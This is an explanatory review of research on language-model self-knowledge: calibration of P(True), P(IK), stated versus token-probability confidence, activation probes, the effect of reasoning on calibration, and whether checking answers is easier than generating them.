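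Kapikiran and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer models, which wrote their answers freely instead of choosing from a list. Each cell gives the AUROC of P(True), followed by the AUROC of the length-averaged likelihood.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
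| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.70 |

Here P(True) did better than the answer's likelihood on TruthfulQA, where it had done worse in Phalod's comparison. This is evidence against a simple rule that self-checks catch reasoning errors but miss misconceptions. The answer format is a likely reason for the reversal. The answers here were freely written, so their likelihood was split among many possible wordings, while Phalod's options had fixed wording. On the medical questions, the likelihood did better for all five models.

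GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was at chance on all three tests. Kapikiran and colleagues don't explain this. The model normally reasons in writing before it replies, so reading its verdict from a single token may be a poor way to test it. Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompt's criterion was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", which isn't quite the same as true. Also, P(True) was applied to the model's single most likely answer, while the likelihood was applied to the best of several samples.

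Outsiders mostly can't repeat the test on the leading commercial models, because they can't see the token probabilities. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash write out the probability that a given answer was true. On 99 trivia questions, the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.92 respectively, far above anything in the table. But the models made only eight and nine errors, so a few different answers would have changed these figures a lot. DeepSeek's scores were also too low, averaging 78% for answers that were right 91% of the time. Rewording the prompt moved 4 to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

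Other tasks give much worse results. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models on questions about tables. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it hardly changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the model with a wrong alternative. So a new reply to "are you sure?" may contain little new information.

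### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before writing any answer. They called this P(IK), for "I know". A system could use it to avoid a bad answer by sending the question elsewhere first.

To get training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output layer, or head, that produces one number from the model's internal state at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the whole model. A well-trained head should give a question with 20 right answers out of 30 a P(IK) of about two thirds.

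The AUROCs below are for the 52-billion-parameter model and measure how well the head separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 |

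A head trained only on trivia transferred very well to arithmetic but hardly at all to story completion. It gave low probabilities to almost everything on stories, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. Adding stories to the training data fixed this. The broader training also helped on GSM8k, which was in neither training set.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used questions alone. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On maths problems, hints towards the solution raised P(IK), but misleading hints also raised it somewhat.

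A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick a number at random and be right about three times in four. The paper credits Owain Evans with this example.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider could?

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. In that case, another model could predict success as well as the model that answers. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines a model as having privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model given the same outside information.

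Kadavath and colleagues had already tried such a test with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, the average P(IK), the probability a model gives that it knows the answer, was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.48 for B and 0.41 for A. So P(IK) reflected something specific to each model, but not much. The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. B predicted its own success better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's success equally well.

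Xiao and colleagues found that larger models were no better at predicting their own success than another model was. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, was right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. This comparison is weak evidence, because Llama got about 78.3% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would have done as well as either model. In a more useful test, the predictors also saw the answers. Qwen, the stronger of the two on MMLU, judged both models' answers better than Llama did, so knowing the subject helped more than having written the answer.

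Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their three models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. One model's success can therefore be predicted largely from signs that another will succeed. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's success from internal activations recorded after a model had read the question. On full test sets, the probes did about as well with another model's activations as with the model's own.

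Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe on a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the best probe on another model's activations, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. When a larger model was added to the comparison, the advantage on two of the three factual tests was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. There was no advantage in mathematics. They suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model can detect the difficulty of a maths problem from its text.

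This design probably exaggerates the advantage. On the selected questions, the outsider was right exactly when the other model was wrong, so any signs of its own success would have misled it about the other model. Even then, the factual advantage was tiny compared with how much P(True) scores vary between models and tasks. When someone is choosing a checker, a second model's better knowledge of the subject would usually matter more than this advantage.

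*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes on activations from before the answer predict success on maths and coding problems, and that the difficulty they pick up is specific to each model. This is compatible with the result for mathematics, because the paper contrasts that difficulty with human judgments of difficulty, and a signal that differs from human judgment can still be available to another language model.

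Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, are just as divided. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for models trained on data about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history, but an outside model given the same history predicted their behaviour better than they did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a complication raised by Song and colleagues, that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. An advantage in self-prediction therefore need not come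 from inspecting internal states.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* measured models' choices instead of their reported probabilities. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. Eight of 11 models did better than random delegation would on graduate-level science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. The correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly earlier was at most 0.32, where 1 would be perfect self-knowledge. Part of that correlation came from surface cues, such as the length of the question, that an outsider can also see. After the researchers controlled for some of these cues, five models, including Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, still showed a significant link on all four sets of questions.

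## Is confidence stated in words as good as token probabilities?

Confidence stated in words is sometimes as good as token probabilities. In chat models from 2023, written confidence was often better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer. In six open models tested in 2026, written confidence was nearly always worse calibrated than P(True). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies scored different sets of answers and asked for the confidence at different moments.

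Researchers turned to stated confidence partly because many commercial models hide their token probabilities and post-training distorts them. A token probability also measures how likely a word is to follow the ones before it, not whether the claim is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example of a sentence claiming that chocolate milk comes from brown cows, which is false even though every word is a likely continuation. A stated confidence at least refers to the claim, and any chatbot can produce one.

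### Early results

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic questions. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type of subtraction question right, they labelled all its answers to that type 30%, including the correct ones.

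GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested on new kinds of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), against 0.37 for the answer likelihood and 0.34 for a P(True) trained on the same additions and subtractions. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worst, scoring 0.155 against 0.104 for the likelihood and 0.117 for P(True). A constant guess scored 0.153 there, about the same as stated confidence.

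In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models to state a probability, without training them to do so. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) for ChatGPT.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated in the same reply as the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
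| Stated in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated for each of four guesses, in one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Tian and colleagues couldn't see token probabilities either, so they used sampling to make rough estimates of the answer probability and P(True). For the answer probability, they sampled ten answers and counted how many matched the most common one.

The advantage of stated confidence was mostly in calibration. Measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against answer rate (higher is better), ChatGPT's stated confidence scored 0.879 on trivia and its answer probability scored 0.869. On science questions, the answer probability scored slightly higher, 0.752 to 0.744. For Claude 1 and Llama 2 70B, stated confidence was better calibrated on trivia but clearly worse at ranking the answers.

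Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that. They suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Methods that use token probabilities did better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, but neither was much use, since random guessing would score 0.5.

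Stated confidence still bunches at a few high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E2B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones, and the bunching persisted even through training that rewarded calibrated numbers.

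### Six open models, asked three ways

The most direct recent comparison is the June 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model, the latter both with plain text and in its usual chat format. For each MMLU question, they asked about all four options in turn, using P(True), a percentage, and the seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE of the six models, followed by the figure for Llama 3.1 70B.

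| | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 / 0.027 | 0.393 / 0.173 | 0.340 / 0.275 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.272 / 0.074 | 0.549 / 0.214 | 0.453 / 0.315 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 / 0.113 | 0.608 / 0.414 | 0.501 / 0.451 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 / 0.022 | 0.429 / 0.394 | 0.240 / 0.426 |

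Instruction tuning raised the ECE of every model under every method. The chat format raised ECE in 12 of 18 cases and lowered it in the other six. In the ordinary chat setting, P(True) was better calibrated than percentages for all six models, and better calibrated than words for all except the smallest Gemma, whose P(True) had an ECE of 0.65.

Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn lowered average confidence by 16 points when measured by P(True), 18 when stated as a percentage and 27 when stated in words. The drop varied widely between models. Stated percentages fell by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed drops of 8 to 22 points depending on the method.

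Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". Their proposed fix, which needs no retraining, is to present the answer as if the user had written it when asking the model for its confidence. This also lowered the average ECE by between 0.06 and 0.18 on school maths problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

Both the explanation and the fix call for caution. The model hadn't chosen most of the multiple-choice answers that the researchers put in its turn. For confidence given as percentages or words, the question changed along with the speaker, from asking about "your answer" to asking about "the answer", so some of the drop may come from the wording.

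The improvement may also come mostly from lowering all the numbers. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so lowering every number by 18 points lowers the ECE by 0.18. On MMLU, the percentages fell by 18.1 points and their ECE by 0.179. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer with labelled answers could get the same benefit by rescaling the percentages. The trick is still worth trying for someone without labels, since it takes little effort.

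### Why the studies seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues found that stated numbers did better than probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found nearly the opposite. One explanation is that P(True) is not the probability of the answer itself. A model can put nearly all its probability on one answer and still give "True" only 60% when asked whether that answer is correct. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues also tested P(True), and in ChatGPT it did worse than the answer probability on all three tests.

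The choice of answers to score probably matters more. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options, only one of which is right. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and states 90% confidence in any answer it is shown. Its ECE is 0.10 when only its chosen answers are scored, but 0.65 when all four options are scored, because only 25% of them are right. The models in the 2026 study behaved somewhat like this. Their confidences in a question's four options should have added up to 100%, but when the answers were in the assistant's turn, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

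A model normally checks only the answers it has chosen, but a check is useful only if it can give a wrong answer a low confidence score. Scoring all the answer options tests this, and the models' stated confidence scores mostly failed this test.

It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for it after the answer. When Tian and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, stated confidence lost most of its advantage, and on science questions it did worse than both kinds of probability.

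Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared ways of measuring 80 models' confidence in the answers they chose on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Having a second model judge how uncertain a response sounds, from words like "probably" and "might", worked better than either stated numbers or token probabilities. Some of this success may be spurious, because small models often ignored the instructions and the second model tended to mark those responses as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the score could predict errors even when the model had expressed no doubt.

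Tao and colleagues also found that post-training improved the calibration of Qwen3 models under all three methods, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it harmed calibration in two models from the same series. The tests differed in several ways, as Tao and colleagues used harder questions, let the models reason briefly first, and scored only chosen answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the measurement method can change which kind of confidence looks better even when the answers are identical. A claim that one kind is better calibrated therefore means little without knowing how the researchers asked for it and which answers they scored.

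### A better signal inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can estimate its confidence with a probe on its internal activations, instead of using the written number or the token probabilities. Several studies from 2026 find that such probes are much better calibrated than the confidence the model writes.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe on the activations at the last token before the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions, and then used it on four sets of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

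| Test | Answers right | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA (hard short facts) | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The TriviaQA comparison favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled trivia questions and the stated confidence used no labels. The other rows are better evidence, since the probe had seen no labels from those tests. The probe also ranked answers better. On EntityQuestions its AUROC was 0.91, against 0.81 for the stated confidence, and rescaling the stated numbers could not close that gap.

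The probe mainly detects whether the model tends to get a question right. It is much worse at telling which of several sampled answers to the same question is correct. Its AUROC on that task was only about 0.65, and picking the sample with the highest score worked about as well as a majority vote. In one case, Qwen3-14B answered that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85%. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe gave 66%, which is lower but still above 50%.

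The same pattern appears in other tasks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a model trained to forecast events had an ECE of 0.093 for its stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it covers, and that activations are more informative after the model has solved a problem than before.

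Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why the better signal doesn't reach the model's stated confidence. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found one direction in the activations that tracked how often the model got a question right and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04, about what two unrelated directions would have.

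The researchers then used a probe's estimate of the chance of success on each question to correct the model's stated confidence. They added just enough of the confidence direction to the activations to move the stated number to that estimate. On a set of maths problems, this cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B. But the model rated its chances from the question alone, without solving it, so the experiment was closer to predicting success than to checking an answer.

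*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models compute a representation of confidence while producing the answer, before the prompt asks them to state it, and retrieve it later when they write the number. This representation also contains information that the token probabilities lack. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence was badly calibrated in all four models, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27. Yet it still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for recalibrated token probabilities.

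Stated confidence does draw on something inside the model, but possibly not on the best evidence of accuracy. Xi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumaran which found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from cases where a model reasoned from corrupted input. Probes detected the corruption, but the stated confidence depended only on whether the final output looked plausible.

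### Does reasoning first help?

Reasoning before stating confidence usually makes the stated confidence better calibrated, if the reasoning considers more than one answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base. All of them reasoned about the question, then about their confidence, and then chose one of ten confidence classes. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, with almost the same accuracy (73% and 72%).

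Qwen3 32B should provide the cleanest comparison in the study because it can run with or without reasoning. But the published tables list identical scores for its reasoning mode and a different model, QwQ, on every test, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Tao and colleagues made the same comparison across several sizes of Qwen3 and also found that reasoning consistently improved calibration.

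To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of thought and then asked the Qwen2.5-based reasoning model for its confidence again. Cutting the passages where the model explored alternatives or changed its approach raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning at all (0.150), though accuracy didn't fall. Removing hedges such as "I think" raised the ECE to 0.109. Removing the part where the model discussed its own confidence raised it only to 0.063. This suggests that the model bases its stated confidence largely on the text of its reasoning, and that one-sided reasoning leads to high confidence.

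It would also explain why step-by-step prompts didn't help the chat models that Tian and colleagues tested in 2023. Those models tended to argue directly for a single answer. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of more exploratory reasoning.

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they forced models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains went with lower accuracy but also with lower stated confidence, so calibration changed little until the chains passed 10,000 tokens, when it worsened modestly in small models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that long reasoning can harm calibration because an argument becomes more self-consistent as it grows, which leads the model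 to report higher confidence. Miao and Ungar also describe reasoning as "contaminating" stated confidence, but they had models state their confidence before the solution, so they didn't test what happens when a model reasons first.

Reasoning models are still overconfident when they lack the facts. Those in Yoon and colleagues' study rarely stated a confidence below 55%. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B reasoned before every answer but was right only 7% of the time. Its ECE of 0.66 implies that its stated confidence averaged around 70%.

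## Is checking an answer easier for a model than producing it?

Whether checking is easier depends on the task. Checking can be much easier when clear rules define a right answer, but only if the model applies the rules correctly. On school maths problems, filtering a model's own answers has typically raised accuracy by a few percentage points. On factual questions, the evidence conflicts, and models have gained almost nothing from choosing among their own answers.

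### Puzzles, proofs and birthdays

Solving a Sudoku can take half an hour, but checking a finished grid only means confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Computer scientists formalize this contrast with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. An algorithm can solve a problem in P in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most researchers expect that some are not.

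The 3-SAT problem is a standard example of a task where checking an answer is easier than finding one. It asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ combinations to search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

P versus NP is limited evidence about language models because it concerns the best possible algorithms, and a language model may fail to carry out even a simple checking procedure. The quick check also works only for answers that come with evidence. Presenting a solution shows that a list of conditions can all be met, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, in general, that no solution exists.

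Many questions, such as the date of Adam Kalai's birthday, have no checking procedure, because confirming the answer takes the same stored fact as giving it. Checking an answer can also be as hard as solving the original problem for other reasons. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Assessing it may raise complex economic questions, whose answers may depend on predictions about climate change.

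### Answering, detecting flaws and describing them

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained each of their models to write answers, say whether an answer had a flaw, and describe the flaw. The same weights did all three jobs, so a difference in performance couldn't come from one model knowing more than another. The main task was summarising one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and people judged the results. The models also did four artificial tasks on which a program could mark both answers and critiques: adding six-digit numbers, solving 3-SAT problems, sorting words alphabetically, and answering reading-comprehension questions from the RACE test.

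To compare the three abilities on one scale, the researchers measured how much each kind of judgement helped in choosing between two answers. The baseline was the average quality of a single answer. For detection, the model generated two answers and the researchers kept the one it considered less likely to be flawed. For critiques, the model criticized each answer, a person or program judged whether the criticism was valid, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

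If a model answers a question twice and each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right, picking one at random gives 60% accuracy. A judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one raises accuracy to 84%, because both answers are wrong only 16% of the time.

Detection and critiques both beat the baseline, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. On summaries and 3-SAT, detection chose better answers than critiques did. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had information about flaws that they didn't state in their critiques. Critiques also fell short of detection on summaries in larger models, but they did better than detection on addition and RACE.

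Saunders and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the evidence from summaries. The detector may have learned that summaries in certain labellers' styles tended to have more flaws, and so done well without identifying any particular flaw. That can't explain the result on 3-SAT, where a program created the examples. The comparison also favoured critiques, because a model could suggest a flaw it was unsure about and the person or program would reject a bad suggestion. Detection had no such check. This makes it more notable that critiques did worse than detection on 3-SAT, and less notable that they did better on addition.

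The human judgements were imperfect too. Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without help, and in 78% when they could see the model's own critiques.

### A formula for the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the advantage of checking with a quantity they called the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers and g is the model that checks them. In self-verification they are the same model. The score that g gives an answer is û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for scores at or above a cut-off and 0 for lower ones. The reweighted model f[w(û_g)] multiplies the probability of each answer under f by its weight, then rescales so that the probabilities for each question add up to one. J is the average true quality of the answers, which is the same as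 accuracy if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Rejection sampling, which discards answers that score below a cut-off, is the simplest case. Here is an invented example with one question, three possible answers and a cut-off of 8.

| Answer | Probability before | Model's score out of 10 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 50% | 9 | 62.5% |
| 14 (wrong) | 30% | 8 | 37.5% |
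| 21 (wrong) | 20% | 3 | 0% |

Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so the gap is 0.125. If the model had scored the right answer 7, only the wrong answer 14 would have remained, and the gap would have been −0.5.

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over questions. In the example it is 0.125 / 0.5, or 0.25.

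The gap resembles verifier gain but can give a very different result. Verifier gain pools the accepted answers to all questions, so a check can score well by rejecting every answer on subjects where the model does poorly. The gap rescales the probabilities within each question, so a check can score well only by telling apart answers to the same question.

### Results on school maths

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used only base models so that differences in post-training wouldn't affect the comparison. Each model generated 128 answers to every question and then judged them. In the single-token check, which works like P(True), the score was the probability of "Correct" relative to "Incorrect". In the written check, the model wrote a short justification, then gave a mark out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict. In the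 last check, the model compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K. The single-token check kept the top fifth of the answers to each question, and the written check kept those scoring at least 8 out of 10. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, single-token | Gap, written | Relative gap, written |
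|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The single-token check produced the largest gains but made two of the bigger models worse. The written check helped less but was more dependable.

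Song and colleagues report that with written scores, the relative gap grows steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The table shows a clear rise, with a dip at 7 billion parameters. The absolute gap shows no such trend.

The relative gap also gives a lot of weight to questions that a model already finds easy. If 127 of 128 answers are right and the check removes the wrong one, accuracy rises by less than a percentage point, but the relative gap on that question is 100%. Larger models probably have more questions like this, so some of the growth in the gap may come from removing rare errors. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on post-trained models, the trend disappeared in two of the three families. The trend is therefore a poor basis for predicting how well today's assistants check their own answers.

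The paper also says that almost no kind of check helped the smallest models. Its figures support this for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but the single-token check raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and by 2.2 points for Llama-2 7B.

When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were trained on the answers they had accepted, the advantage of checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model's single answers improved, but it became less likely to produce at least one correct answer across many samples, because training had also reinforced wrong answers it had accepted. This decline didn't occur when the researchers filtered the answers with true labels.

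### Facts and Sudoku grids

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering raised no model's accuracy by as much as one point and slightly lowered the accuracy of several. Qwen-2 72B got 41% of the questions right and gained 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that answering correctly depends only on whether the model learned the fact, so checking adds little. However, they tested facts only with the single-token check, which was the less reliable method on maths.

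This result is consistent with the earlier evidence that P(True) can rank answers to trivia questions. A model may recognise which questions it tends to get wrong, yet be unable to pick the correct answer from those it generates for a given question. Recognising those questions can help it decide whether to answer, but leaves the gap at zero.

Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested on sudoku gained nothing from filtering their answers using their own checks, although sudoku should be ideal for self-checking. The 288 puzzles had four rows, four columns and the digits 1 to 4, so a complete check only has to look at twelve groups of four digits. The models reasoned in writing both to solve the puzzles and to check them. Qwen-2 72B did improve, solving 8.8% of the puzzles before filtering and 25.8% after, a far larger gain than any model made on maths. Qwen-2 7B solved about 2% with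 or without filtering, and Llama 3 70B did slightly worse with it.

Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training text included many examples of people checking maths solutions but few of people checking Sudoku grids. A model that is right only 1 or 2% of the time may also have produced no correct answer to many of the puzzles, in which case the filter had none to select.

### Does a gap appear when a fact is rare?

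People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre argue in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that language models show a similar difference. To confirm a fact, a model only has to choose between two words, but to state it, the model has to produce a whole sequence from its full vocabulary.

Nobody outside the companies can count how often a commercial model saw a particular fact in training. So Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. Tests after every pass through the data showed that all eight models could confirm the facts before they could state them, though in most models the gap closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability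 to confirm them declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap between confirming a fact and stating it depends on how much exposure a model has had to that fact. With too little exposure, the model can do neither. With somewhat more, it can confirm the fact but usually can't state it. With enough, it can do both.

A test for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 used stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Performance was generally better on recent and widely reported events. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it and rejected an altered score 88% of the time, an average of 84%. If it had perfectly judged the half of the scores it could produce and guessed at random on the rest, it would have averaged 75%. In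 this case, checking drew on knowledge that the model couldn't produce when asked.

Averaged over all three subjects, that advantage disappears. The last column below applies the same coin-toss calculation to each model.

| Model | States the right answer | Checks correctly | Expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
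| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 18 to 39 points between the first two columns of figures. But guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the exact scores or prices. They define a correction for guessing but don't apply it to these gaps. Allowing for guessing removes nearly all of the difference, though an average can hide real advantages on some facts if the models score below chance on others.

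More reasoning didn't help the models recall facts. It also made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept statements as true. At the higher reasoning setting, the model accepted 90% of the true statements, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of the false ones, down from 64%.

Davidson and colleagues also dispute the earlier finding that facts show no gap between producing and checking. They suggest that the models in that study had seen the facts often enough for both abilities to catch up. That seems unlikely, because the best of those models got fewer than half of the questions right. A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Song and colleagues made each model choose among its own answers, so the wrong candidates were all ones the model was likely enough to generate. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, including the right one, and didn't test selection among a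 model's own answers. Their results are more useful to someone choosing between two given basketball scores than to a system that has only its own guesses.

The invented facts may also have been easy to check. The false statements Davidson and colleagues describe for this experiment pair the invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject these because the pairing was unfamiliar, even if it couldn't tell the right cure from another invented one.

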